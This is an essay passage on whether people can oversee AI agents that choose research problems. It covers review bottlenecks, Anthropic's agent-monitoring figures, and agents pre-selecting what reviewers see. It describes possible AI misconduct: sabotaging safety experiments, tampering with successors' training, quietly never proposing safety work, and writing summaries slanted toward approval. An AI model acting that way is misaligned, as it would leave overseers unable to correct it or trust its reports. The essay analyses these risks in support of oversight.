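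Letting agents choose problems in AI research carries a further risk, because their choices would affect their successors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that people could lose important oversight of the research process, and that AI systems might sabotage safety experiments or tamper with the training of later models. An agent could do similar damage less visibly by never proposing a certain safety experiment, since there would be no faulty result for anyone to find.

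### Could people just review the agent's proposals?

Perhaps an agent could propose the problems, and people could reject the bad ones and keep the final decision. Research councils already work like this, with scientists submitting proposals and a panel deciding which to fund, though its members could not have written most of them. Judging a proposal usually takes far less time than inventing it, and an agent might suggest excellent problems that no person would have considered.

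This reply is good where reviewers can recognise a valuable problem, but it works less well if they depend on the agent's description of it. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a system's summary may leave out a drawback that matters to people, or present the plan in the most attractive way. The agent need not be deceptive for this to happen, because an agent trained on approvals will tend to write whatever gets approved. A research panel has some protection against this, because rival scientists know the field and can explain what an applicant has left out.

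Having a person judge each proposal also limits how fast the work can go. Suppose the person needs an hour to judge a proposal and the agent then needs ten hours to carry it out. If the agent becomes ten times faster, the whole job takes two hours, and the review accounts for half of it. However fast the agent becomes, the job can't take less than an hour. Each improvement therefore gives the company a stronger reason to shorten the review. Human review has already become the bottleneck for code at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

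Anthropic's monitoring is an example of large-scale review. Mint reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it was taken and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automatic review. People saw about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000, and other AI systems chose which ones. The monitoring was for dangerous behaviour, not poor choice of problems, which would be harder to detect automatically.

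The company expects this imbalance to grow. According to The Decoder, it thinks the most likely future is one where people keep control of direction while a firm of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each person would then direct the equivalent of 100 to 1,000 workers. Nobody could review every subproblem at that ratio, but people might not have to. They could set the main goal, let the agent choose subproblems within a fixed budget and fixed permissions, and require approval before it exceeded the budget, gained access to a new system or took an action it couldn't reverse. The agent could then decide to predict Saturday's arrivals without asking, but it would need approval to change how the hospital records them.

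Human review can even make results worse. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team, strong players at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Gwern writes, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. A person reviewing an agent's plan for a proof might do similar harm by rejecting a step that looked pointless. But chess players agree on what counts as winning. When a reviewer and an agent disagree about the goal, the agent can't be more accurate than the people whose goal it is, though it may help them see what follows from it.

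A reviewer also sees only the problems on the list. If an agent considers 1,000 possible projects and submits five, it has already done most of the choosing. People could ask for a random sample of the rejected projects, or add some of their own, but they would have to know enough about the field to notice what was missing. Kozak, the school social worker who writes tasks for Mercor, knew that one family was living in a car. An agent with access to her school's records might suggest clearer case histories and earlier warnings about absence, and a reviewer could reasonably approve both without learning that someone ought to call the children's mother.
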